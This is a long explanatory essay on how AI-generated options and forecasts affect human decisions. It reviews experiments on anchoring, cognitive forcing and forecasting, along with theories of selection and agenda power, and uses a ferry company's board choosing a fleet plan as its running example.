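In *Creative Momentum Transfer*, Fan, Liu and colleagues ran a larger experiment that asked 247 people to propose ways to reduce plastic pollution in cities, in two rounds of five to seven minutes each. Some saw two or three suggestions from GPT-4 in the first round, others saw the same suggestions in the second, and a control group saw none. Three specialists then rated the final proposals on seven-point scales.

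Early suggestions led to the highest ratings and the closest imitation. People who saw them early, under the heading "AI-generated ideas", averaged 6.01 for creativity, compared with 4.94 in the control group. Their proposals were also closer in meaning to the model's suggestions, with a distance score of 0.59 compared with 0.84 for the control group. People who saw the suggestions late received ratings between those of the early groups and the control group.

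The late groups improved most between rounds, by up to 0.88 points. Fan and colleagues call this a "pivot" that encourages more divergent thinking. But the late groups' proposals also moved 0.23 closer to the model's suggestions, so the model supplied much of the new direction. The specialists' ratings of originality, one part of the creativity score, did not differ significantly between the groups.

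Imitation helped here because the suggestions were good. The researchers had corrected errors in them by hand, and the suggestions had scored 5.3 out of 7 for creativity beforehand. The early groups also had two rounds to work with them instead of the late groups' one. The experiment included no poor suggestion like the route over Texas that several pilots accepted, so it cannot show whether writing first protects people from a bad plan.

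Labelling the suggestions as AI-generated did not reduce anchoring either. People who knew the ideas came from AI stayed closer to them (a distance of 0.61) than people who saw them under the heading "Ideas from others" (0.73). An organisation still has good reasons to label a model's options, but it should not expect the label to make people more independent.

### Asking for questions instead of drafts

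Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, compared different ways for a model to help with an idea that a person has already had. Their 486 participants, also recruited online, looked for new uses for car parts such as cameras and sensors. Most wrote a first idea alone and then worked with GPT-4.1 in one of three modes:

- Rewriting: the participant entered an idea of up to ten words, and the model turned it into a full proposal.
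- Suggestions: the model offered three alternative ideas and later three ways to develop the chosen one, and the participant did the writing.
- Questions: the model used facts and analogies to prompt alternatives, then asked questions about the one the participant picked.

Another group used an ordinary chatbot however they liked, and a control group had no model. Four people from a car manufacturer's innovation department rated the results. The diversity score measured how far a typical idea was from the average idea in its group.

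| Help from the model | Quality | Diversity | Ownership (1–7) | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.68 | 0.343 | 6.11 | 57 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 2.70 | 0.378 | 4.99 | 50 |
| Suggestions | 2.78 | 0.333 | 5.24 | 58 |
| Questions | 2.96 | 0.379 | 5.71 | 60 |
| Rewriting | 3.11 | 0.309 | 5.03 | 41 |

Compared with no help, rewriting improved quality by 0.55 standard deviations and questions improved it by 0.36, while suggestions and the ordinary chatbot made no significant difference. Questions scored 0.76 standard deviations higher than rewriting on diversity and 0.57 higher on ownership, but also 0.86 higher on workload. As the table shows, answering the model's questions felt about as demanding as working alone. An organisation that chooses questions therefore loses most of the effort savings a model could have provided.

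In a sample of 20 conversations in the rewriting mode, 90 per cent of participants accepted the model's version without developing it further. In the question mode, one participant proposed using car cameras for video calls. The model pointed out that the cameras could work in low light and infrared, and the participant turned the idea into a security system.

Maier and colleagues repeated the experiment with 640 people, who invented products for university students. Questions and rewriting now improved quality almost equally, by 0.49 and 0.50 standard deviations. Questions again led to more diversity and ownership than rewriting, but the diversity advantage was no longer significant when the model rewrote ideas in several steps and let people choose between versions. The suggestion mode, which had no clear advantage over rewriting in the first experiment, produced much more diverse ideas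 in the second. The benefits of questions for quality and ownership are therefore better established than the benefit for diversity.

### Committing to an answer first

Cognitive forcing means interrupting a quick judgement so that a person has to think before continuing. Doctors do this with checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried it on decisions made with AI advice. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI system gave advice that was sometimes wrong.

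The researchers tested three forcing designs. In the first, people chose an answer, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the advice, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. Other participants saw the advice and an explanation of it immediately.

People in the forcing groups relied less on wrong advice than those who got it immediately, but they still sometimes followed it when they would have done better alone. The designs that most reduced overreliance were also the least liked, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. The main result combines the three designs, so it is only indirect evidence for deciding before seeing the advice. Buçinca and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people made better decisions when they saw a recommendation after making their own choice.

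Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing procedures failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give to language models, notes that forcing can make automation bias worse in some settings, and mentions doctors who tire of alerts. A procedure that interrupts every small decision may teach people to click through it. This is less likely to happen to a board that makes one large decision a decade than to a duty manager who gets a warning with every schedule.

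Another approach is to show only part of the machine's reasoning, so people have to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes two experiments, with 264 and 210 participants, in which people found the shortest path through a network and corrected short texts. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. Full explanations may have helped because these answers are easy to check. Across five other studies cited in *AI Watchdog*, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. A ferry plan could make checking easier by printing each ship's length beside the length of the piers it would use.

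### Looking for reasons against the answer

People using the "consider the opposite" technique list reasons their current answer might be wrong. Before accepting the draft's price of 20 million for a small ship, the finance director would list reasons the true price could be much higher, to balance the facts that the draft's figure had brought to mind.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar exercise on AI-written plans. The experiment gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews. For each task, a model had produced a plan listing the steps and a draft based on it. Three of the five plans contained a deliberate error. Before giving a final verdict, one group named an assumption behind a step in the plan. A second group picked the most critical step and considered what would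 happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a control group did neither.

People who named assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans, and those who asked "what if" accepted the most. Only the difference between those two groups was significant, so the main results do not show that naming assumptions is better than no exercise. Doing both exercises did not help further. An additional analysis in the paper ranks the groups' accuracy in the opposite order and also reverses which tasks were harder, so the researchers may have coded the outcome the wrong way round. Participants found the "what if" exercise more helpful, although it worked less well.

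In August 2025, the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a research organisation that studies how people make decisions, ran much larger experiments with 3,793 adults in the United Kingdom and the United States, described in *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025). One group answered without AI, a second could choose to consult a version of Google's Gemini, and a third had to consult it before answering. A fourth had to consult a "reflective" version, which asked questions instead of giving answers. It was instructed, among other things, to ask people to consider the opposite perspective.

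Each scenario had two versions, which differed in a detail that should not affect the answer. To test anchoring, BIT asked whether the number of babies born in the United States each day was more or less than either 100 or 50,000, said that the number was random, and then asked for an estimate. The correct answer is about 9,900. The other scenarios tested these biases:

- Sunk cost: staying with a worse meeting room because of money already spent on it.
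- Outcome bias: abandoning the better of two routes because it once led to a missed flight.
- Decoy effect: moving away from a cheap magazine subscription when a third, plainly inferior option joins the list.

The table shows how far the irrelevant detail moved people's answers. The anchoring figures are differences between median estimates, and the others are in percentage points.

| Bias | No AI | AI gives answers | AI asks questions |
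|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring (births per day) | 24,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Sunk cost | 29 | 16 | 24 |
| Outcome bias | 32 | 10 | 25 |
| Decoy effect | 10 | 30 | 17 |

The reflective version had no significant effect on any of the four, but it made people's answers to two related moral dilemmas more consistent. When BIT removed the AI and tested sunk costs and decoys again with new scenarios, the groups no longer differed, so people do not seem to have learned a lasting habit.

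The large drop in anchoring when the AI gave answers has limited relevance to a board, because a model can supply the number of births but cannot look up the best fleet. The anchor also came from the question rather than the model, so the experiment shows that a model can correct someone else's anchor, but not that people can resist one set by the model.

The decoy result is a reason for caution about lists of options. The inferior option was a print subscription at the same price as print and online access together. The AI identified this option as a way to push people towards the bundle, but still recommended the bundle. A list of ferry options could have a similar problem if it included two charter plans at the same price, one with fewer sailings. The plan with more sailings would look like a bargain by comparison, even if buying a ship were wiser than either.

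Many people using the reflective version also gave up. BIT reports that 65 per cent of them finished, compared with 94 per cent of those without AI. The reflective version took almost four minutes longer. The people who left differed from those who stayed, and BIT calculates that some of the results could shrink or reverse under worst-case assumptions.

Asking people to "consider the opposite" may still work, since neither Ghosh and colleagues nor BIT specifically asked them to argue against the model's answer. A general invitation to reflect has less support. A plain warning could be a simpler alternative. Vicente and Matute (2026) report three experiments in a medical setting in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, where warnings about AI errors and biases reduced the effect of those biases on people's decisions.

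### From online volunteers to a board

A fleet plan is unlike the tasks in these experiments. The experiments on timing and on questions used short creative tasks. Most participants were not experts in the subject, and none had anything to lose if an idea failed. The people in BIT's experiments and those who swapped ingredients were also members of the public, though several of their problems had a right answer. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) points out that research on overreliance has mostly used multiple-choice decisions of this kind.

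Directors know their business and can take weeks, so they may have better options of their own. But they work in a group, and a director who has put an option in writing may feel obliged to defend it. Writing first could then lead directors to anchor on their own options instead of the machine's. None of these experiments tested that risk in a board.

The experienced pilots' choices suggest that experts also need help to avoid anchoring. The evidence on whether cognitive forcing helps professionals is mixed. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which mental health professionals trained to recognise thinking errors made fewer mistakes on written cases. It also describes a study in which training in cognitive forcing did not reduce medical students' errors.

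### The ferry board's meeting, rearranged

The ferry board could use the better-supported remedies by changing the order in which its directors see things:

1. A week before the meeting, the planning officer sends each director the surveyor's report, the passenger figures and the budget, but no options. Each director writes three options alone and estimates the price of a small ship.
2. The model asks each director questions about those options without rewriting them. It might ask the author of the one-large-ship plan how islanders would reach the hospital during a breakdown.
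3. The officer circulates the directors' options together with the model's own list, labelled as the model's and with a warning that it may contain errors. Directors can add to the list, combine options or drop them.
4. Whoever supports an option names the assumption it depends on most and puts the evidence beside it, such as the hull survey for the refit.
5. Each director records a first choice before the officer reveals which option the model recommends.

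Writing options first and answering questions have the most direct support. Recording a first choice has some support, mainly from decisions much simpler than this one. Naming assumptions is less certain to help, but it takes only a few minutes and produces something the board can check.

The written estimates also let the board see how far the model's figures moved people. Suppose the finance director first estimated that a small ship would cost 30 million, saw 20 million in the model's draft and settled on 26 million. She has moved 40 per cent of the way to the model's figure. If a new quotation from a shipyard explains the change, the draft has helped her find a better estimate. If she can't give a reason, the board should ask for another quotation before it relies on the lower price.

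It is reasonable for seven directors to each spend an hour on this before a meeting about ships that will sail for twenty-five years. Spending an hour would make no sense for the duty manager on a night when two ships break down, but he could still take a minute to sketch his own plan before opening the model's.

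## Can leaders tell which option is best?

A good plan helps the ferry company only if the board picks it. The board's gain from choosing depends on how many plans it sees, how much they differ in value, and how well it can tell which are better. A short formula combines these quantities and shows when it is worth asking a model for more options.

### What a longer list is worth

Suppose the values of possible fleet plans follow a bell curve with a standard deviation, s, of 10 million. The board looks at n plans and takes the one it thinks is best. Compared with drawing a plan from the list at random, it can expect to gain

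s × r × m(n)

Here r is the board's selection accuracy, the correlation between how good plans look and how good they turn out to be. The last term, m(n), is the average value of the highest of n random draws from a bell curve, in standard deviations above the mean. It is 0.85 for three draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.04 for thirty.

The best-looking of ten plans will therefore look 1.54 standard deviations better than a typical plan, on average. If the board judged perfectly, the plan's true value would be higher by the same amount. With an accuracy of 0.3, its true lead would be only three tenths of that, and with an accuracy of zero, the board's choice would be no better than picking at random. The table shows the expected gain in millions.

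| Plans on the list | Accuracy 0.3 | Accuracy 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| 30 | 6.1 | 12.3 |

A board that judges plans well gains more from choosing among three than a board that judges poorly gains from choosing among ten. With three plans, a board could double its gain by doubling its accuracy or by lengthening the list to about 14. With ten, it would need more than 500 plans to match the effect of doubling its accuracy.

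Extra plans take almost no work to produce with a model, but the directors still have to read them. If they have less time for each of ten plans than they had for each of three, their accuracy may fall. A board whose accuracy falls from 0.6 to below 0.33 would have done better with three plans. The planning officer may therefore do more good by paying for a second hull survey than by asking for seven more drafts.

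The formula assumes that the board judges good plans as accurately as bad ones, and that the plans' values are independent and follow the same bell curve. This would make the tenth plan as likely to be good as the first, which may be wrong if the model's best ideas come early.

The plan the board rates highest will tend to turn out worse than estimated. If each estimate is the plan's true value plus a random error, the highest estimate probably includes an error in that plan's favour. With ten plans and an accuracy of 0.3, the chosen plan would look about 51 million better than the average plan but turn out 4.6 million better. It would still be the right choice, but the board should not spend the 51 million in advance.

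### When the plans stand or fall together

Plans for one company share its circumstances, and plans from one model are often alike as well. If young families leave the islands, all four fleet plans will lose passengers. Let c be the correlation between the values of any two plans on the list. The shared part of their value does not help the board choose, so the formula uses only the part that differs:

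s × √(1 − c) × r × m(n)

With c at 0.75, the square root of 1 − c is 0.5, so the spread among the plans falls from 10 million to 5 million. Accuracy in this version is measured within the list, after removing whatever the plans have in common, and it will usually be lower too. If the directors' errors about each plan stay the same size while the real differences between plans halve, an accuracy of 0.6 falls to about 0.35. The gain from choosing among three plans then drops from 5.1 million to 1.5 million.

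Similar options therefore leave less to gain from choosing well and make the better plan harder to recognise. But if the plans really are worth nearly the same, a wrong choice does little harm, and the board could reasonably stop arguing and take the one that is easiest to carry out.

### A forecasting contest on Kickstarter

Few researchers have measured how accurately people select among business options, because doing so requires outcomes for the rejected options as well as the chosen one. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, avoided this problem by using Kickstarter, a website where people pledge money to help launch new products. They took 30 American technology projects that were still raising money in the autumn of 2025 and asked people and language models to predict which would raise the most. All the projects had started after the models' training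 data ended, so the results could not have been in that data. The researchers published the predictions before the results came in.

The models and the people all worked from the same 500-word summaries, which left out names and any sign of how the fundraising was going. Each of 19 models made 870 comparisons, judging every project against every other in both orders. The researchers also had 346 managers, recruited online, judge three pairs each, and pooled their answers into a single ranking. Three people with MBA training and experience in fields such as banking and venture capital ranked all 30 projects on paper, on camera and without any software.

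The rank correlation in the table is 1 if the predicted order matches the real one and 0 if the two are unrelated. The last column compares the money raised by each forecaster's top five projects with the money raised by the true top five.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Share of top-five money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best model) | 0.74 | 79% | over 83% |
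| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers, pooled | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | 50% or less |

Parts of the paper state that the best investor ranked about 60 per cent of pairs correctly, but 67 per cent fits better with a correlation of 0.45. The managers' figure of 0.19 is for the pooled ranking, so it does not show how accurate a typical manager was.

Comparing the best of 19 models with the best of three people favours the models, just as the Air Force's comparison favoured AI by setting its best system against ordinary staff. The gap between Gemini and the best investor narrowly missed statistical significance. But the models averaged 0.51, so even a typical one did slightly better than the best investor. In a second round with 26 new projects and no human forecasters, Gemini scored 0.63 and a version of GPT-5 scored 0.69.

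The managers could reach 85 per cent despite their poor correlation because the money was so unevenly spread. Two projects, a control ring for keyboard users and a modular vacuum cleaner, raised more than $900,000 between them, while several others raised less than $100. Any forecaster who ranked both in the top five captured at least 78 per cent of the money, so the column mostly shows who spotted those two products. A chooser can misjudge most options and still do well by picking one that is worth more than all the others together. The formula also assumes that outcomes follow a bell curve, which these do not.

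### An easy distinction

The models may have had an easier task than "strategic foresight" suggests. The paper's list includes 17 apps, websites and other software projects, none of which raised more than $15,600. The eight projects that raised the most were all physical products. Ranking every physical product above every software project, and treating projects within each group as tied, gives a correlation of 0.63 with the money raised, well above the best investor's and not far below the best model's.

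The same rule gives 0.58 for the 26 projects in the second round, so its fit to the first round was not just the result of choosing a rule after the outcomes were known. Much of the models' lead may come from real knowledge of what kinds of project people back on crowdfunding sites, which the investors evidently used less. That knowledge would be little help in choosing between four fleet plans, because all four involve ships.

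Crowdfunding totals differ from the results of a strategy in other ways:

- They arrive within weeks, whereas the ferries will sail for decades.
- They measure how much money the public pledged, and a project can raise a fortune and then fail to deliver its product or make a profit.
- They depend on what thousands of strangers do. The result of a fleet plan depends partly on the people who chose it, who have to order the ships, train the crews and keep to the timetable.
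- No rival changes its prices in response to a forecast.

Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde acknowledge most of these limits. They think their result applies best to early screening, such as a company sorting through possible acquisitions.

As in the battery simulation, general ability did not reliably predict which model would do well. Of three standard tests, only Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert-level questions, was significantly related to performance in the contest. Claude models came near the bottom despite high scores on other tests. Newer models have since replaced most of these.

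### Adding a person to the model

Adding human judgement to a stronger forecast can make it worse, though many organisations would expect a person and a model to do better together. When Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde averaged Gemini's ranking with the best investor's, the combination scored 0.67, below the 0.74 Gemini scored alone. They call this an "augmentation trap".

Whether that happens depends on how much the two forecasters' judgements overlap. If their accuracies are a and b, and their forecasts correlate at q, an equal average has an accuracy of about

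(a + b) / √(2 + 2q)

The investors' rankings correlated with those of the leading models at between about 0.2 and 0.58. With the model's score (a) at 0.74, the investor's (b) at 0.45 and the correlation between their rankings (q) at 0.58, the formula gives an equal average of the two a score of 0.67, which matches what the researchers found. Giving the model more weight would raise the score to 0.74 but no higher, because the investor's ranking would add nothing to the model's. If q were 0.2, the equal average would score 0.77, because a weaker judge can improve on a stronger one when the two are right about different things.

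Everyone in the contest read the same summaries, so people had little chance to be right about different things. A ferry director may know things that a summary leaves out, such as that the harbour master on one island is about to retire or that the crews hated the last big ship. The experiment also only averaged finished rankings, so it does not show what would happen if a person and a model discussed the projects before ranking them.

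Averaging several models did not reliably improve the forecasts either. Gemini and GPT-5 Mini together scored 0.77, a gain too small to distinguish from luck, and larger groups did worse than Gemini alone. Repeating one model ten times made no difference on average across the four models tested. Runs of one model share their training, so they share most of their errors. If runs correlate at 0.9, ten of them hold about as much information as 1.1 independent forecasts.

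### Agreeing with experts

Most tests of language models as judges compare their ratings with experts' ratings. Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions*, made this comparison using two sets of 60 business models, one written by AI and the other submitted to a competition. They varied the language model, the role it was told to play and the wording of the request. Single evaluations were often inconsistent and biased, but the aggregated rankings tended to resemble those of human experts.

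The practical lesson for a company is not to trust one answer from one chatbot. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) likewise notes that model judges vary a good deal in quality from task to task, and that someone has to check them against people's judgements.

A model that agrees with experts can save them time, but that agreement does not show that the model can pick winners, because the experts may be wrong. A model that agreed perfectly with the weakest Kickstarter investor would have had almost no accuracy. Experts and models may also make the same mistake, such as preferring plans that use the language of successful companies.

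Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde cite a correlation of 0.52 between a model's evaluations of start-up pitches and those of venture capitalists. Suppose the venture capitalists' own accuracy was 0.45, the same as the best investor's. Given only those two figures, the model's accuracy could be anywhere from −0.53 to almost 1. The model could be much better than the experts if it agreed with them where they were right, or worse than chance if it shared only their errors. Telling which is true requires comparing the model's evaluations with the start-ups' outcomes.

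### When people use a model to help them choose

Someone who doesn't want to hand over the decision could use a model to understand the options better. Kanis, Mann and Stumpf-Wollersheim (2026) tested this in *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints*, the experiment in which a model gave people a wider but shallower view of a problem. The 348 participants had all held jobs with responsibility for business strategy. They watched pitch videos for two start-ups, one selling a bottle that filters water and the other a charging and storage device for power sockets. They then listed the pros and cons of each and predicted which would do better. The bottle had already succeeded and the charger had failed.

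Some participants could question GPT-4o, which the researchers had set up to give weighted pros and cons based only on the videos. Some had three minutes for each start-up. The table shows the number of topics a person covered, the average number of points per topic, and the share of people who picked the bottle.

| Condition | Topics | Points per topic | Correct choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit, no model | 4.1 | 2.4 | 62% |
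| No time limit, with model | 9.4 | 1.6 | 66% |
| Time limit, no model | 3.2 | 2.4 | 54% |
| Time limit, with model | 4.2 | 1.5 | 65% |

The changes in breadth and depth were clear, but neither change in the share of correct choices was statistically significant. This does not show that the model did not help. When people had no time limit, the results were compatible with anything from a loss of about 11 percentage points to a gain of about 18. Everyone also judged the same pair, and a different pair might have given a different answer.

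People may also have taken in less than their longer lists of topics suggest. Participants could copy points from the model, and those who used it remembered fewer of the points they had written themselves. They also felt more overloaded and more rushed, even with no time limit. Kanis and colleagues warn of "copy-and-paste representations", in which people list a factor without understanding why it would make one option succeed. A director who lists nine topics but understands little about any of them may find it harder to say which one should decide the choice.

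A model's own forecasts can mislead too. Share prices are a useful test because the results are public. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) gave models the past returns of individual shares and asked for short-term forecasts. Such returns tend to reverse, but the models expected recent trends to continue. Their forecasts were too optimistic overall, and the ranges they gave were too narrow.

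When the researchers told a model to think step by step, use a statistical model and beware of this specific bias, the effect shrank by at most a third, according to Princeton's (2026) notes on a talk by Green. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026), in *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, also found recurring reasoning failures in four models' share recommendations, including misunderstandings of finance and reliance on outdated information.

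Share prices are unusually hard to predict, since other investors have already acted on most of what anyone knows, so these results do not contradict the Kickstarter contest. But the error they show could also affect a fleet plan. If passenger numbers have risen for five years, a model might project the same trend for another twenty and make the large ship look like the obvious choice. A narrow range around that forecast would discourage the board from asking what happens if the trend changes.

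### How ratings changed once people did the work

Few studies carry out the rejected ideas as well as the favourites. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, did this for research ideas about language models. In an earlier study, expert reviewers had scored ideas generated by an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet higher than ideas written by researchers. For the new study, 43 researchers each took one idea at random, spent about 100 hours carrying it out and wrote a short paper. Expert reviewers then scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas had come from.

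| Overall score (1–10) | Before the work | After the work |
|---|---|---|
| 24 AI ideas | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| 19 human ideas | 4.6 | 4.0 |

Scores fell by about two points for the AI ideas and about 0.6 for the human ideas. This put the human ideas ahead, although with so few projects the final difference was not statistically significant. The researchers drew ideas at random instead of picking the highest-rated, so the tendency of top-rated options to fall short of their ratings does not explain why the AI ideas fell so much further.

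The reviews suggested a reason. Before the work was done, reviewers tended to assume that a method would succeed and scored the idea on that basis. Afterwards they could see whether it had, and they noticed missing comparisons, high computing costs and weak experiments. Some AI ideas were also harder to carry out than they sounded. One relied on a nonexistent collection of ethical dilemmas. Six included having people assess the results, but the researchers used automatic checks instead to save time and money. Leaving out those six did not change the conclusion.

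In the same study, the correlation between overall scores before and after the ideas were carried out was −0.09 for the AI ideas and 0.16 for the human ideas. Experts reading proposals in their own field could barely tell which would turn out well. With a correlation of 0.16, choosing the highest-scored of ten proposals would gain, on average, about a quarter of a standard deviation over choosing at random.

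Those correlations are imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence intervals run from about −0.5 to 0.3 for the AI ideas and from about −0.3 to 0.6 for the human ones. Reviewers also disagree, which pulls the correlations towards zero, and the final scores were opinions about the projects rather than measures of their later influence. The AI system dates from 2024, and a newer one might propose more practical experiments.

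The gap between the two groups still matters to a board that mixes its own plans with a model's. If the model's plans look better than they are and the directors' plans do not, the directors will choose the model's too often, however carefully they rank the plans within each group. Before voting, the ferry board could test a small part of each finalist, such as by chartering a large ship for a month or asking a shipyard for a firm quotation. The directors would then have evidence more like what the reviewers had after the work than before it.

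### If the model chooses better too

In the Kickstarter contest, the models were better than people at choosing, which makes it harder to defend the division of labour often described as machines proposing and people choosing. Suppose the same accuracies applied to four fleet plans with a spread of 10 million. Taking the plan the model ranked highest would gain 7.6 million on average, while taking the board's top choice would gain 4.6 million. The board would need about 14 plans to choose from to match the model's gain from four.

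Giving the board the last word does not combine these gains. If the directors follow the model only when they agree with it, they choose their own favourite every time and gain 4.6 million. The model's ranking helps only if it sometimes changes their minds, and they would need some way of knowing when it should.

Leaders might say that they know things the model does not, but much of that knowledge could go into the brief. If a director thinks the harbour master's retirement matters, the planning officer can add it and ask the model to rank the plans again. Sceptics such as the strategy researchers Teppo Felin and Todd Zenger would reply that the most valuable strategies come from a new theory of how a business could work, which past data cannot supply. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde accept that their contest did not test this. Even if the sceptics are right, a typical board may not have such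 a theory or recognise a good one.

A better forecast also doesn't settle what the board should want. The formula treats each plan's value as a single number, which the researchers in the contest had defined in advance as dollars raised. Suppose everyone agrees that the large ship would earn 12 million with 40 winter sailings cancelled, while the two small ships would earn 8 million with 10 cancelled. The small ships are the better choice only if avoiding a cancelled sailing is worth more than about 133,000. A model could estimate the directors' figure from their past decisions, but because that figure describes what they want, they have an authority to correct it that they don't have over a forecast of next year's fuel price.

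That suggests asking separately what each plan would lead to and how much each result is worth, although a vote usually merges the two questions. The case for human judgement is much stronger on the second. There are also reasons unrelated to accuracy for keeping the decision with people, such as having someone to hold responsible.

An organisation can find out how good its own people are by recording their forecasts and checking them against what happens. It would need about 85 forecasts for an 80 per cent chance of telling an accuracy of 0.3 from zero. A board that buys ships once a decade will never make that many fleet decisions, but its directors could forecast monthly fuel costs, cancelled sailings and passenger numbers on each route, and reach 85 within a year or two. If the model makes the same forecasts on the same day, the board will also learn how often the model and the directors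 disagree and which is usually right.

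## How much power does the author of the option list have?

Whoever chooses which plans a board sees can leave it with a plan it likes no better than doing nothing, even if the board judges every plan perfectly and resists anchoring. Political scientists call this agenda power. The main results about it concern officials, managers and advisers who want something from the decision, so those results apply to a language model only as far as their assumptions do.

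### A list of 7, 8 and 9

In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) studied public bodies that propose a budget for voters to accept or reject. Voters cannot amend the proposal, and if they reject it, a fallback such as last year's budget applies. In the main model, the proposer wants the largest budget it can get, knows what the voters will accept, and faces a single vote.

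The same reasoning applies to the ferry company. Suppose the fleet plans differ only in how many daily sailings they give the smallest island. The island has 1 sailing now, the board would like 4, and the planning officer who writes the list would like 10. The board cares only about how far a plan is from 4, and it accepts any plan that is at least as good as the present service. Since 7 is as far from 4 as 1 is, the board will accept any plan with 1 to 7 sailings. The officer therefore proposes 7, and the board accepts it.

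If the officer adds plans with 8 and 9 sailings, the board still takes 7, because it likes both new plans less than the present service. The list of three leaves it no better off than the list of one. Adding a single plan with 4 sailings would end the officer's advantage, because the board would take it. The officer could still protect the plan for 7 by drafting the plan for 4 badly, with an inflated cost or a late start. The value of a list to the board depends on how good its best option is for the board, which is hard to judge from the number of options.

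### A bad fallback helps the author

The officer's power also depends on what happens if the board rejects the whole list.

| Daily sailings if the board rejects the list | Most sailings the board will accept |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 |

Romer and Rosenthal gave the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the larger the budget voters will approve for the new one, although the best size for the new bridge does not depend on the state of the old one. If the old bridge is bad enough, voters approve a budget that every one of them thinks is too large. Romer and Rosenthal warned that a rule cutting every public agency's fallback budget to zero could therefore increase spending, although its supporters hoped it would do the opposite. They also proposed a test using school districts in Oregon, where the law based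 the fallback budget on a figure from 1916. They predicted that districts with a low figure would now spend more than similar districts with a high one.

Whoever writes the list usually also describes what will happen if nobody acts. Suppose a draft wrongly states that the island's only ship will fail next year. The board then thinks the fallback is 0 sailings and accepts 8, which is worse for it than the service it really had. Romer and Rosenthal's model leaves out such mistakes by assuming that everyone is fully informed. The board should check the description of doing nothing as carefully as it checks the options. It could also improve the fallback before asking for plans. If it chartered a boat that raised the service to 3 sailings, the officer could get the board to accept no more than 5.

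The order of votes may also affect which plan a board chooses. Suppose the first of three directors ranks the refit first, then the small ships, then the large ship. The second prefers the small ships, then the large ship, then the refit, and the third prefers the large ship, then the refit, then the small ships. The chair puts two plans to a vote and then puts the winner against the remaining plan. If the directors always vote for the plan they prefer of the two, whichever plan enters last wins. If they look ahead to the second vote, a different plan wins, but the result still depends on the order. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, a 1987 article, notes that earlier theorists expected such foresight to reduce agenda power considerably, but argues that they underestimated this power because real committees can arrange votes in more ways than the theorists allowed.

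### The right to decide and control over the decision

In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the chooser knows exactly what each option is worth, but boards usually know less than the people who draft their plans. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over the decision "real authority". A superior can always overrule a subordinate, but if she knows much less than he does and their aims are not too far apart, she does better to approve his proposal than to risk picking something worse.

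In their model, neither side knows at first which projects are good, and both can find out at a cost. Some projects are so bad that a superior who has learned nothing would never pick one herself. The subordinate's favourite project is worth something to her on average, though less than her own favourite. Her expected gain is

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − the cost of finding out

Here B is the value of her best project, E is the chance she finds out enough to pick it, and e is the chance the subordinate does. α is the share of B she can expect from the subordinate's favourite project.

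For example, suppose a board uses an AI drafting system, B is 10 million, α is 0.6 and finding out costs the board 5E² million. The board's best choice of E is then 1 − αe. The table compares a poorly informed drafting system with a well-informed one.

| | System informed 50% of the time | System informed 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Board finds out enough to choose for itself | 70% | 43% |
| Board approves the system's proposal without knowing better | 15% | 54% |
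| Board's expected gain | 5.5 million | 6.6 million |

When the system improves, the board sensibly checks less and gains more, although it now controls fewer than half of its decisions. But this depends on the board being right about α. If the well-informed system's proposals were worth only 0.2 of B and the board kept checking as little, its gain would fall to about 4.5 million, less than it would have gained with the poorly informed system.

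Overload and urgency also shift real authority to the subordinate. Aghion and Tirole note that company directors who wait for the annual report before looking into anything usually have to approve it.

One part of their theory fits AI badly. They argue that a superior may gain by interfering less, because subordinates who expect her to overrule them put less effort into finding good projects. A language model will draft just as many plans however often they are rejected, although the planning officer who writes the requests might well give up.

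### Rejecting good plans to get better ones

Armstrong and Vickers (2010), in *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*, consider a chooser who can check the proposed project but cannot see which others were available. The chooser sets a rule for which projects are acceptable, and the proposer then picks its favourite among those that meet it.

The economist's blog post *A Model of Probabilistic Rules for Project Acceptance*, inspired by their work, has an example with two projects. Project A is always available and is worth 9 to the proposer and 10 to the chooser. Project B is available 70 per cent of the time and is worth 7 to the proposer and 100 to the chooser. A chooser who accepts anything worthwhile will always get A and never learn that B existed. A chooser who refuses A will get B whenever it is available, which is worth 70 on average. Refusing A leaves the chooser with nothing 30 per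 cent of the time, but it is better on average as long as B is available more than 10 per cent of the time.

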